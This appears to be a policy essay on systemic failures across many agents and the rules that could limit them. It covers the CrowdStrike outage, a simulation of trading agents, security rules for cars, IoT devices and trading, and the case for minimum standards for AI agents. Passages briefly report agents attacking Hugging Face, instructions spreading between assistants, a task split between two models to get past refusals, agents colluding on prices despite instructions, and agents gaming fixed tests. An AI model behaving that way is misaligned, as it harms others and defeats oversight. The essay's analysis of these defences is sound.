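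Variety among operating systems limited the damage. Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage*. An organisation with a mix of operating systems would have lost only some of its computers, although any service that needed both kinds of computer would still have stopped.

Varying the timing of the update would have been a cheaper remedy. If CrowdStrike had updated 1% of the affected machines first and waited for problems, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged updates and given customers more control over where and when they install them. Machines updated last wait longer for protection against new threats, so the supplier has to weigh that delay against the risk of a bad update.

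CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of the Windows machines running its software were back online ten days later. Having a single supplier helped, because one company could find the cause and correct the file for everyone.

### Different models, same selling rule

Agents can also run on different models and still act alike. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated AI agents that manage the savings of many clients. Each agent forms a view of 20 large American shares and trades on it. To protect clients, half of the agents automatically sell shares when prices become volatile, and 30% automatically halve their holdings when the client has lost more than 15%. Their trades move prices, and other agents react. The underlying price movements come from real data for 1990 to 2022.

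Kohli first calculates how many independent investors such agents amount to. For a very large population, the answer is

N = 1/[(1 − h) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)H)]

Here h is the share of the variation in agents' views that comes from the individual client, and ρ is the share of the variation between models that all providers have in common. H, the sum of the providers' squared market shares, measures concentration. One provider had 80.5% of chatbot use in September 2026, so H was 0.66. With Kohli's estimates of 0.4 for h and 0.48 for ρ, millions of agents amount to 2.0 independent investors. Spreading them over very many small providers would raise this only to 3.5, because the providers' models still have much in common.

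Agents that act like two independent investors might be expected to cause worse crashes than agents that act like three and a half. Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading pushed the market down in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The drop they caused was about 1.4% when they managed 5% of the market. The table shows how this figure changes under each measure.

| Measure | Change in the fall caused by agents |
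|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | no measurable change |
| Views that depend more on the individual client | +3% to +6% |
| Random noise added to each agent's view | 0% to +12% |
| Trades spread over five or ten days | −24% or −36% |
| Different settings for the protective rules | −43% to −52% |
| A limit on the agents' daily trading in a sell-off | −27% to −59% |
| Trades over five days, different settings and a limit together | −63% |

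More providers made no difference because an agent that dislikes one company usually sells its shares and buys those of another, which leaves the market as a whole about where it was. The protective rules make agents sell everything at once, in response to the same prices whichever model they use. Setting the rules at different levels makes some agents sell early and others late or not at all.

The kind of variety that helped most also depended on the rule. When every agent used the volatility rule, different settings reduced the fall by 65% and slower trading reduced it by 19%. When every agent used the loss rule, slower trading reduced the fall by 34%, while different settings had no clear effect. Clients with different portfolios already reach a 15% loss at different times, so varying the limit adds little.

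Timing mattered again when Kohli compared the agents with older automated advisers that had the same views but reviewed each client only once a month, on staggered dates. The agents caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as the older advisers did. In Kohli's replay of the 2020 stock market crash, agents managing 10% of the market deepened the crash by 8.6 percentage points. The combined measures reduced this to 2.5 points, although that estimate is very uncertain.

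A greater variety of providers reduced the damage from a fault in one of them. When a false signal misled the provider that served 80% of agents, the market fell by up to 1.05%. When it misled one of ten equal providers, the market fell by 0.19%. The gain is smaller than it looks, because an eighth as many misled agents still caused nearly a fifth of the damage, and ten providers offer more chances of a breach. When the signal reached every provider at once, the number of providers made almost no difference.

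Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting dependence on any one model before a crisis. Kohli's results support this as protection against a provider's failure, but not as a way to stop agents from selling together. The combination of measures reduced the fall by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions. None of the measures that worked had a measurable cost for clients, but random noise made agents trade so much that clients lost the equivalent of up to 2.3% a year.

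The simulation has two gaps that could change the conclusion. It leaves out traders who bet against the agents, as some did against Knight Capital, and its agents follow fixed rules instead of being language models. If real agents chose their own protective rules, those running on the same model might choose similar settings, and a mix of providers could reduce joint selling after all.

### What variety costs

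Every additional type brings more code to secure. Schneier argues that one operating system set up by experts is safer than two set up by people who know each less well. An attacker who needs only one way into a network can also choose the weakest of its systems, so adding a second system can make the network less safe. In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), Dave Aucsmith compares software to aircraft, whereas Microsoft's critics had compared it to crops. Airlines standardise their fleets because it makes planes cheaper to buy, operate and maintain, even though a design defect could then ground the whole fleet. A company with several operating systems may also have to write its own applications once for each.

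Repairs also take longer when several suppliers have to fix the same flaw. If each supplier takes ten days on average, and repair times follow an exponential distribution (most are short and a few are very long), the last of five suppliers finishes after about 23 days on average. In a weakest-link system, everyone stays at risk until then. Deutsche Telekom could quickly repair its own customers' routers after the Mirai outbreak, but the cameras and recorders in the main botnet came from dozens of manufacturers.

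Agents can also misunderstand one another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists six ways in which groups of agents fail, including misread messages and wrong assumptions about what another agent knows or wants. Both could be more likely when the agents run on different models. If one agent writes "done" when it has sent an order and another takes this to mean that the goods have arrived, testing each agent separately would find no defect in either. A fixed message format can prevent some of these errors, but a mistake in the format then affects every model that uses it.

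Reid and colleagues also warn that agents tend to reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently. A company that asks five models to check a contract may get fewer than five independent opinions if the models see one another's answers before giving their own. Having them answer separately would preserve that part of their independence, but it would lose any corrections they might have made together.

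## Minimum security rules for cars, connected devices and trading systems

Variety among agents does little to protect a system that a single bad agent can bring down. Such a system becomes safer only if its worst agent improves or loses the power to do damage. Governments have written rules with this aim for cars, household devices and trading programs, and the rules work in three ways.

A property rule requires every product to have, or lack, a certain feature. British law, for example, bans guessable default passwords, and an inspector can check this by examining one camera. A process rule requires manufacturers to follow certain practices, such as assessing risks and repairing flaws as they are found. It can cover threats nobody foresaw when the rule was written, but inspectors have to judge compliance mostly from paperwork. An entry limit applies at the point where an agent acts on the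 shared environment. American brokers have to check each order before it reaches an exchange and block it if it is too large, whatever went wrong in the program that produced it.

| Rule | Main type | Applies from | Who checks | Heaviest sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155, in the EU | Process | July 2022 for new types of car, July 2024 for all new cars | A government authority, before sale | Loss of approval |
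| UK product security regime | Property | 29 April 2024 | The manufacturer, then a regulator | Recall, or a fine of £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Property and process | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for the rest | Often the manufacturer, then national authorities | Recall, or a fine of €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |
| US Rule 15c3-5 | Entry limit | July 2011 | The broker, then regulators | Fines and suspension |
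| EU algorithmic trading rules | Entry limit and process | 3 January 2018 | The trading firm, then national regulators | Fines and loss of licence |

### Cars

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), a treaty rule from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires a car manufacturer to get two approvals. The first is a certificate, valid for at most three years, that the company manages cyber risks from the design of a car until the last one of its type leaves the road. The second is an approval for each type of vehicle. To get it, the manufacturer must assess the type's risks, including a long list of threats in an annex, and protect the vehicle against them. The authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks, and must refuse approval if the assessment, protection or testing falls short. The manufacturer must report new attacks and confirm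 that its protections still work at least once a year.

The regulation gives few numbers. Protections must be "proportionate", and manufacturers must deal with new threats "within a reasonable timeframe", so much depends on the authority's judgement. Britain's authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, describes the approach as audit-based in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, and its auditors interview people as well as reading documents.

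This creates a weakest link among the approval authorities. Countries that apply the regulation accept one another's approvals, so a manufacturer could take its cars to the most lenient authority. To discourage this, the regulation requires each authority to upload its methods and minimum performance levels to a shared database at least 14 days before it first grants an approval under them. Other authorities can object, and a UN working party settles any remaining disputes.

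Great Britain has applied the regulation to new types of vehicle only since 1 June 2026, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*. It had exempted cars from its rules on connected devices in February 2025, so for 15 months neither rule was compulsory there for new types of car. Many models had EU approval anyway. The United States and China have not joined the treaty behind the regulation, so it did not cover the robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan.

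Evidence of the regulation's effect is mainly opinion. According to a UNECE working party, participants at a workshop for countries that regulate vehicles concluded that its main impact came from the duty to assess risks. They also warned that treating the annex of threats as a checklist could make the requirements less effective. *Security Analysis of LTE Connectivity in Connected Cars* (2025) found weaknesses in the mobile connection of Tesla cars and matched them to the regulation's requirements. To exploit these weaknesses, an attacker would have to be close to the car and overpower the signal of a real phone mast. The study does not measure the regulation's effect, which would require comparing cars designed before and after it.

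The regulation defines risk as harm "to the organization or to an individual", which includes people in other cars. The risk assessment must cover a car's interactions with external systems, and the annex lists an attack that disables the manufacturer's servers. But the authority approves one vehicle type at a time, and the manufacturer doesn't have to work out what happens to a city if every car of that type stops at once. A car that brakes gently to a halt when it loses its connection could be approved. The cars in San Francisco were held up by an overloaded help desk, which is not a cyber threat.

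### Household devices in Britain

Britain's rules for connected consumer products are much shorter. The government's guidance, *Regulations*, lists three requirements. Manufacturers may not use universal or easily guessable default passwords, must publish a way to report security problems, and must state the minimum period for which they will supply security updates. The law does not set the length of that period, so a manufacturer can comply by announcing a short one.

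Importers and shops also have duties, which helps when the manufacturer is abroad and hard to fine. Each product needs a statement of compliance, but the manufacturer writes it and needs no outside test, according to InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act*. The Office for Product Safety and Standards can order a company to stop selling a product or recall it, and can fine the company up to £20,000 a day for a continuing breach. The rules exclude most laptops and desktop computers, smart meters, medical devices and electric car chargers.

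*Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a survey for the government's technology department, DSIT, provides a rough baseline from just before the law applied. Of the manufacturers surveyed, 52% met the password rule for all their products and 27% met the rule on update periods. The true figures were probably lower, because only 33 of the 394 manufacturers on the researchers' list took part, and some refused because they feared the consequences of admitting a breach. The researchers also looked at public information about 70 companies and judged that 46% met the password rule at least partly.

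Days after the deadline, the testing company SafeShark checked 124 products on sale and found that 92 failed, according to Advanced Television's *Huge non-compliant rates in connected devices* (2024). SafeShark sells this kind of testing, so it had an interest in finding failures. Only 41% of the manufacturers' websites explained how to report a flaw, and missing information like this may explain many of the failures.

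*The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) has the longest record of the share of manufacturers worldwide that offer a way to report flaws. The share rose from 9.7% in 2018 to 27.1% in 2022, about 4 percentage points a year. It fell in 2023, when the researchers added many companies to their list, then rose by nearly 12 points to 35.6% in 2024, the year the British law took effect. In 2025 it rose another 5 points to 40.5%. The timing suggests that the law helped, but the changing list of companies makes the size of the 2024 increase uncertain.

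At three British retailers, every popular manufacturer in the 2025 sample had a reporting policy. The sample covered at most 15 manufacturers per retailer and only the best-selling products, so it provides little evidence about obscure brands.

Those obscure brands matter most in a weakest-link system, and new ones keep arriving. Of the 68 manufacturers that Panesar and colleagues added to their list in 2025, only 24% had a reporting policy, compared with 43% of those already on it. The average can therefore improve for years while the worst products on sale get no better. Panesar and colleagues calculate that at the current rate every manufacturer would have a policy by about 2040, though they expect EU law to speed this up.

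A reporting policy also can't prevent a botnet by itself. It lets a researcher tell the manufacturer about a guessable password, but someone still has to fix it. None of these studies measures whether fewer British devices are infected or whether botnets carry out fewer attacks.

Even perfect compliance would take years to have its full effect, because the law does not cover devices that people already own. Suppose households replace a tenth of their devices each year and every new one is safe. If infections last six hours on average, as in one of the earlier estimates for Mirai, households must replace about 77% of vulnerable devices before an outbreak dies out by itself. That would take nearly eight years, and other countries would have to replace their devices too.

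Schneier argues in *The UK Bans Default Passwords* that one country's ban on default passwords benefits everyone, because manufacturers seldom make a separate version of a product for each market. He notes that California banned them before Britain did, in a 2018 law that took effect in 2020. But a manufacturer that sells in neither place doesn't have to change its products.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

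The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers far more products, including almost any hardware or software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network. Cars, medical devices and certified aircraft equipment have their own rules. Products must reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" and with secure default settings, according to Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions* (2025). These are property rules, although the first depends on what people know at the time, so a product full of undiscovered flaws can satisfy it.

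The act also requires manufacturers to assess a product's risks and to handle its vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for as long as people are likely to use it, if that is shorter. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years. Products that could do more damage, such as smart locks and baby monitors, go through a stricter assessment. National authorities can buy products under a false identity to check them. The European Commission can order the recall of a product that complies with the act but still poses a serious risk.

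Unlike the car regulation, the act deals directly with harm to strangers' networks. Its first annex requires manufacturers to minimise their products' negative impact on services that other devices or networks provide. The owners of the services that Mirai attacked in 2016 lacked this protection, because camera makers had no such duty to people who had never bought their cameras.

Most of these rules do not apply until December 2027, and products already on the market by then are exempt unless somebody substantially modifies them. Only the reporting duties are in force. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and send an initial assessment within 72 hours. They must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available (ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet*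 (2026)). All reports go through one website, which is now live and run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (Markovic's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026)).

These duties extend to older products. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* adds that they continue after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, although the duty to handle vulnerabilities ends then. A manufacturer may therefore have to report that attackers are using its old cameras, even though it no longer has to repair them. It also doesn't have to search its old products for flaws, because the reporting deadline runs only from when it learns of an attack.

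Mirai infected 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours, so a manufacturer could have met the one-day deadline and still sent its first warning after those infections. The reports may be more useful against later versions of a botnet, which often reuse the same flaws for months.

There is no evidence yet of the act's effect. The Commission must assess the reporting website by September 2028 and the act as a whole by December 2030. By contrast, product security rules in the United States lack definite deadlines, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Comparative Analysis of National and Regional Product Cybersecurity Frameworks* (2026).

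### Limits on trading orders

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. It applies to brokers that send orders to an exchange or let customers do so. The broker must block any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit for the customer or the broker itself. It must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. The broker must control these checks itself rather than leave them to customers. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the checks comply with the rule.

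At the time of its failure in 2012, Knight Capital had such a limit, set at $2 million, on the account that collected its unwanted shares, but it had not linked the limit to any automatic control. Its unwanted positions grew by roughly $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have stopped the program in about one second.

The rule had been in force for a year by then. Regulators punished Knight afterwards, but nobody outside the firm was required to test its controls beforehand. An exchange could enforce its own limit on every firm, but it would see only the orders sent to it, not each firm's positions elsewhere.

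The EU's rules go further, requiring firms that trade by algorithm to set maximum values and volumes for their orders, limit how many messages they send, and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Firms must test each program before using it and stress-test their systems every year at twice the busiest traffic of the previous six months. The rules also explicitly require that a program not contribute to disorderly trading, which harms the market as a whole. Exchanges must provide test environments and be able to halt trading.

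An error at Citigroup in London partly tested this approach under British rules, which stayed similar to the EU's after Brexit. In May 2022 a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority later found that the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the order but passed the rest to a selling program. The program sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, and several European markets fell briefly. Two regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024.

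The controls prevented a far larger accident, but they were badly set. Some produced only a warning that the trader could dismiss, and no hard block rejected an order thousands of times too large. A law that requires a limit does little if the firm can set the limit too high or let an employee override it by dismissing a warning.

These individual cases don't show how many errors the rules prevent in an ordinary year, because blocked orders seldom become public. Regulators could learn much more by collecting data on the number and size of the orders that firms' controls reject.

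An entry limit also stops only orders that exceed it. The fund company in 2010 intended to sell $4.1 billion of contracts, and nothing suggests that it couldn't afford to, so a check for mistakes or credit would probably have let its order through. The EU's requirement to test for disorderly trading addresses this problem more directly, but only if the test includes other traders' reactions.

### What applies to AI agents in late 2026

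Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is the closest thing to a general minimum standard for AI. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but sets no numerical level. The systems must withstand errors and faults as far as possible, including those that arise when they interact with people or other systems. Their makers must guard against attackers who corrupt training data or feed a model deceptive inputs. These rules cover some of the dangers of a shared environment.

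The article was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers have since agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. For many types of high-risk system, the companies that build them will check their own compliance. Software that also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act can satisfy the article's cybersecurity requirements by meeting that act's requirements, but it must still meet the article's accuracy and robustness requirements.

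A system's purpose determines whether it is high-risk. The list includes AI that selects job applicants, evaluates borrowers' credit or helps to run road traffic and electricity grids, but not a general assistant that reads e-mail, a coding agent or a program that trades shares. Vehicle law covers self-driving cars instead. Since August 2025, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, but this duty does not apply to everyone who builds an agent with such a model.

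The Cyber Resilience Act may cover more agents than the AI Act does. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, an agent program that a company sells for installation on a computer counts as a product, and so do the manufacturer's online services that the program needs to work. A service that customers use only through a website generally falls under a different EU law, which concerns the security of the company providing it. Free open-source agents are covered only when somebody supplies them commercially. Whether the act covers the OpenClaw assistants through which a planted instruction spread in simulations therefore depends on who distributes them and how.

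The United States has so far taken a voluntary approach to AI agents. In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body that writes technical standards, asked for advice on securing them, and the next month it started an AI Agent Standards Initiative. The initiative's subjects include how an agent can prove its identity and whose authority it is using. NIST can't fine a company for ignoring its standards, but laws and government contracts sometimes make them compulsory.

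The Gradient Institute wrote *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* for the Australian government in August 2026. The report identifies who can act on each risk and describes gaps that neither single organisations nor voluntary groups of them can close. It makes no policy recommendations and imposes no duties. It also does not cover direct interactions between two consumers' agents, such as personal assistants whose owners exchange files.

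### Agents and harms left uncovered

The remaining gaps are easiest to see by comparing the rules with the failures they might have prevented.

| Failure | Closest rule | What the rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control that amplifies braking | UN Regulation 155 | Reactions between cars that work as designed |
| A fleet that stops after losing its connection | UN Regulation 155 | Accidental faults, and the effect of many cars stopping together |
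| Old cameras in a botnet | Cyber Resilience Act | Repairs to products sold before December 2027 |
| Instructions that spread between assistants | Cyber Resilience Act | Many online services and non-commercial software |
| Many trading agents that sell together | EU algorithmic trading rules | The combined effect of firms that each stay within their limits |

Most of these rules cover each product or firm separately. That works for a flaw like a guessable password, but not for a braking wave or a joint sell-off, which involves many cars or trading systems at once. China's halt to new robotaxi permits after the Wuhan stoppage was an exception because it restricted the size of whole fleets, but it was a temporary response, not a standard that a company could meet in advance.

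There is a separate gap for agents that have not been put on the market. The AI Act exempts research and testing before release, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers only products supplied commercially. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model. Laws against hacking can still apply after such an attack, but neither act would have required OpenAI to show beforehand that its test environment could contain the agents.

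## Should every deployed agent have to meet a minimum standard?

None of these laws sets a level of robustness that every AI agent must meet. The economic argument for such a minimum standard, which predates AI agents, starts from the observation that people may be willing to pay for protection only if others do the same.

### When a neighbour's neglect makes protection a bad buy

Kunreuther and Heal's *Interdependent Security* (2002) studies airlines that pass luggage to one another. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag from an airline that doesn't screen. Two companies whose agents exchange files are in a similar position.

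Suppose a disaster would cost either party 1,000. A party without protection has a 0.1 chance of suffering a disaster that starts with itself, and a 0.2 chance of passing one to the other party. Protection costs 90, slightly less than in the paper's example. It removes both of these risks, but its buyer can still suffer a disaster passed on by the other party.

If the other party is protected, buying protection saves an expected loss of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, which is more than the 90 it costs. If the other party is exposed, it may cause a disaster for the buyer anyway. The model counts only one disaster per party, because a second bomb does little further harm to an airline that the first has ruined. Protection therefore helps only in the 80% of cases where the other party doesn't cause a disaster, so it saves 100 × 0.8 = 80, which is less than the 90 it costs.

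| Expected cost to a party | Other party protected | Other party exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Buys protection | 90 | 90 + 200 = 290 |
| Stays exposed | 100 | 100 + 0.9 × 200 = 280 |

The situation is stable if both parties buy protection and pay 90 each, or if both stay exposed and expect to lose 280 each. When both are exposed, neither wants to buy protection first, because its cost would rise to 290. A law requiring both to buy protection would then save each of them 190.

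This trap exists when protection costs between 80 and 100. If it costs between 100 and 280, even an agreement between the parties to buy it would not hold. At a price of 150, for example, both would be better off if both bought protection, but each could then save 50 by dropping out.

The size of the problem depends on how easily harm passes between the parties. In the example, an exposed party poses twice as much risk to its neighbour as to itself. If the risk to the neighbour were 0.02 instead of 0.2, protection would still save a party 98 when its neighbour was exposed, and there would be little reason for a law.

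A larger network makes the trap worse. When one compromised computer can reach all the others, each exposed neighbour reduces the remaining value of protection by a fifth. Protection that saves 100 when everyone else is protected saves only 13 when nine neighbours are exposed, and about 1 when nineteen are. Kunreuther and Heal prove that the saving approaches zero as the number of exposed neighbours grows. The saving falls much less among airlines, because a bag can go to only one of them. With ten airlines, protection still saves 82.

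### Why liability needs a standard of care

An alternative to setting a minimum standard is to make people pay for the harm they cause, which might seem simpler. Varian compared two such rules. Under one, strict liability, one party must compensate the other for a failure, however careful it was. The other party, if sure of full compensation, loses nothing when the system fails, so it has no reason to make an effort. This does no harm if the first party's effort is enough, but in a weakest-link system one idle party ruins the result for both.

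Under a negligence rule, a court sets a level of due care, and only a party that falls below it has to pay. If both parties meet the standard, neither receives compensation, so both still want the system to work. Varian shows that this rule can produce the best level of effort in a weakest-link system. At that level, x*, a little more effort by both parties would bring a joint benefit equal to its joint cost: (v₁ + v₂)P′(x*) = c₁ + c₂.

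Suppose two owners each value a working system at 1, and their costs per unit of effort are 0.1 and 0.5. Under the reliability function from the first section, P(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ, the second owner stops at a reliability of 50% if there is no standard, and the first has no reason to do more. Their combined net benefit is highest at 70%. A due-care standard at that level raises it from 0.58 to 0.68, but the second owner's share falls from 0.15 to 0.10, so that owner would not adopt the standard voluntarily.

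Taxes and rewards can't always solve this either. Naghizadeh and Liu (2015) prove in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* that no such scheme can always produce the best level of security while keeping everyone in voluntarily and paying for itself. Their counterexamples include weakest-link systems. Anyone who leaves the scheme still benefits from the protection the remaining members buy, so a government must be ready to compel people or spend public money. Compulsion can be cheap, though. In the two-party example, a tax of just over 10 on exposed parties would make both buy protection, so neither would pay the tax.

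Varian's results also limit the case for a standard, because identical owners in a weakest-link system need no law if they settle on the best of the stable outcomes. For example, if both owners had costs of 0.3, they would choose 70% reliability by themselves, the same level a court would set. Kunreuther and Heal's identical airlines can get stuck because they may settle on the worse outcome and because each airline's protection partly benefits the other. Varian notes that a legal standard can help people settle on the better outcome by letting everyone know what to expect from the others.

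The case for a mandatory standard therefore rests mainly on differences between owners, especially on owners who bear none of the harm. In a weakest-link system, one such owner brings reliability down to zero. The owners of the cameras in the Mirai botnet bore almost none of the harm. Companies that deploy AI agents usually bear some of the damage, but not all of it. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a company that counts its own loss from a breach but ignores outsiders' losses, which are e times as large. If outsiders lose three times as much as the company (e = 3), the company considers only a quarter of the total damage when it decides how much to deploy and protect.

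### Can anyone certify robustness?

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, makes one of the most direct proposals for a minimum standard. Agents would have to meet minimum standards of robustness before entering a market where agents deal with one another. They would receive certificates and have to renew them as tests improved. Each agent would also need a reliable way for authorised people to stop it.

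Testing agents against a minimum standard can't cover attacks that nobody has invented yet. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* explains that no test can prove an agent lacks a hidden capability, although one example is enough to prove it has one. Test results also go out of date as the other agents in the environment change. Even for a known attack, a tester would need about 3,000 failed attempts in a row to be 95% confident that it works less than once in a thousand tries.

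One option is to test agents repeatedly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, recommends a thorough first audit, new tests about every three months, and frequent updates to the standard itself. This would catch agents that are vulnerable to recently discovered attacks, but an attacker with a new method could still have weeks to use it before the next test.

A minimum standard could instead require only what an inspector can check. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) sets out what this takes for records of an agent's actions. Inspectors must decide beforehand which policy applies, which actions it covers, who writes the records and what counts as a breach. The records must link each permission to the details of the action, so that permission for one payment can't justify a different one. They must also be complete, since someone could delete entries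 from a log and then sign what remained. The paper does not test its method or address responsibility in chains of agents that delegate to one another, and the second omission is a serious gap for shared environments.

Good records help people find the cause of a failure but don't prevent it. Limits on spending and on the number of actions can reduce the damage, and inspectors can test whether they work. A minimum standard built from such features is feasible now, but no one can yet establish that an agent is "robust" well enough to certify it.

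### Agents outside the law's reach

A national standard doesn't bind a developer abroad, and it is hard to enforce against someone who downloads a model and builds an agent at home. Breeden said in June 2026 that openly released models might be only four to eight months behind the most advanced closed ones, and that people can break through their safeguards. A company can issue identities to the agents on its own platform, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that self-hosted agents have no comparable issuer.

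A standard can be worthwhile even if it doesn't cover every agent. Suppose a standard makes agents ten times less likely to be compromised but covers only 900 of the thousand independent agents in the first section's example. The chance of at least one compromised agent on a given day would fall from 63% to 17%, compared with about 10% under full coverage. The hundred agents outside the standard would account for just over half of the remaining compromises.

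This calculation works for accidents and for attackers who choose targets at random. An attacker who can recognise the uncovered agents will concentrate on them, and in a weakest-link system that may be enough to cause the harm. Tomašev and colleagues want international agreements that leave no safe havens for dangerous agents, but such agreements would take years and might never include every country.

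A quicker remedy is to enforce the standard where agents connect to something valuable. Kunreuther and Heal suggested that the airlines' trade association could require its members to screen all bags, and that each airline could refuse transfers from airlines that didn't. A bank or an exchange can likewise refuse a foreign agent, even if it has no power over the agent's developer. This would be harder for an e-mail system, because much of its purpose is to accept messages from strangers.

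### The cost to small developers

Much of the cost of certification is the same however many users a developer has. If a test costs $100,000, a developer with a million users can recover it by charging each of them 10 cents, while a developer with a thousand users would have to charge each of them $100.

Stricter duties can also discourage well-funded companies from building agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) considers a higher standard of care for agents that specialise in one field. Companies such as OpenAI and Google might then avoid building specialised agents and leave the work to firms with less money, whose agents could be less safe.

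Exempting small firms would recreate the problem the standard is meant to solve. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises rules that apply only to large developers because smaller organisations can also build or deploy dangerous agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a narrower concession, in which disclosure requirements depend on a developer's size. A government could also pay for small firms' tests. In Kunreuther and Heal's model, subsidising protection has the same effect on the decision to invest in it as taxing those who go without.

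The lack of a minimum standard also puts careful developers at a disadvantage. Safety checks use computing power and slow an agent down, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that safer agents could lose customers to cheaper ones. A common standard removes this disadvantage for the checks it requires, so some small developers might benefit from it.

### One standard, one common flaw

If every developer has to pass the same test, many may buy the same approved component to do so. A flaw in that component would then affect agents that otherwise have little in common.

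In the earlier example, five equally common types of agent each have an independent 10% risk of a fatal flaw. Suppose a required filter reduces each independent risk to 2% but has a 1% risk of its own flaw that would disable every agent. The chance that at least one type fails drops from 41% to about 10%, while the chance that most agents fail rises slightly, from 0.9% to 1.0%. The filter therefore greatly helps a weakest-link system but doesn't help a threshold system that breaks down when most of its agents fail.

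The law can reduce this danger by specifying a result and letting developers choose how to achieve it. A rule such as "no more than $1,000 in payments without approval" allows many designs, whereas a list of approved filters allows only a few. Some danger remains because developers may all prefer the cheapest solution.

A fixed test also encourages developers to prepare only for that test. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to learn to stay just below fixed limits, and recommend that the people monitoring a market keep some of their measures secret and change them. But a developer can't easily challenge a failed test without knowing what it measured.

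### Could a few firms tip the rest?

A universal standard would be unnecessary if protecting a few important agents led the other owners to protect theirs. Heal and Kunreuther (2004), in *Interdependent Security*, call this tipping. In their example, three airlines each face a loss of 1,000 from a bomb. Protection costs the first two 85 each and the third 200. The third is the most dangerous because it has a 0.3 chance of passing a bomb to each of the others, compared with 0.1 for each of the first two.

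When no airline is protected, protection would save the first airline only 100 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 63, which is less than the price of 85, so it doesn't buy. The second airline is in the same position. If a regulator makes the third airline buy protection, the saving for each of the other two rises to 90, so both buy it voluntarily. The expected cost falls from 433 to 85 for each of the first two airlines and from 352 to 200 for the third.

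Heal and Kunreuther prove that, under certain assumptions, the smallest group able to lead the rest to follow is also the cheapest to persuade. This group consists of the members that endanger others most, which for AI agents might mean a few large model suppliers or the operators of widely used tools.

Tipping can't happen among owners of AI agents if every incident adds its full damage to the last one, because the value of protection then doesn't depend on what others do. A company that loses more customer data in each attack may be in this position. Tipping also can't work on an owner who bears none of the harm, because protection saves that owner nothing no matter how many others buy it. But attackers can make tipping easier if they turn to the remaining unprotected targets, which gives the owners of those targets more reason to buy protection.

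Schroeder de Witt and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that compliance by the major companies is not enough in a weakest-link system because one operator of unchecked agents can contaminate an environment that everyone uses. They therefore doubt that voluntary frameworks, including the one for AI agents that Singapore published in January 2026, will give adequate protection. Tipping may still work among companies that would all suffer from an attack, but an owner with nothing to lose has to be legally required to meet the standard or kept out of the environment.

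### Rules for agents or for their surroundings

Testing agents individually cannot catch every harm. In an experiment described by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, an attacker gave the difficult but harmless-looking parts of a task to a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but harmful parts to a weaker, more permissive model. Together the models completed a task that neither could do alone, although the capable model never accepted a harmful request.

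*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that some threats require controls on the communication between agents, even when each agent is well secured. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite simulated markets in which written instructions not to collude had no measurable effect on agents' pricing. Collusion fell when the market recorded breaches and imposed penalties. The result concerns one kind of misconduct in a simulation, but it suggests that a minimum standard should not consist mainly of instructions in an agent's prompt.

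Limits in the environment can also stop failures whose cause nobody understands, as the circuit breaker did in 2010. Tomašev and colleagues therefore make the rules of the market their first layer of defence and the safety of individual agents their second. But they add that the first layer depends on the second. An order to halt does little if agents ignore it or have already passed their work to other agents that keep going.

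In some environments, nobody could order every agent to stop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that no single operator can stop a cascade that runs through several platforms, and that it is unclear whether the law would protect an operator that triggered a general halt. Requiring every agent to respond to a recognised stop signal would at least make such a halt technically possible. The signal would also need protection against forgery, because an attacker who forged it could stop every agent at once.

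### Four ways to set the requirements

These arguments bear differently on the four main policies that researchers and officials have proposed.

| Policy | Who has to comply | Who enforces it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal minimum | Every deployed agent | Governments | One level has to suit very different agents |
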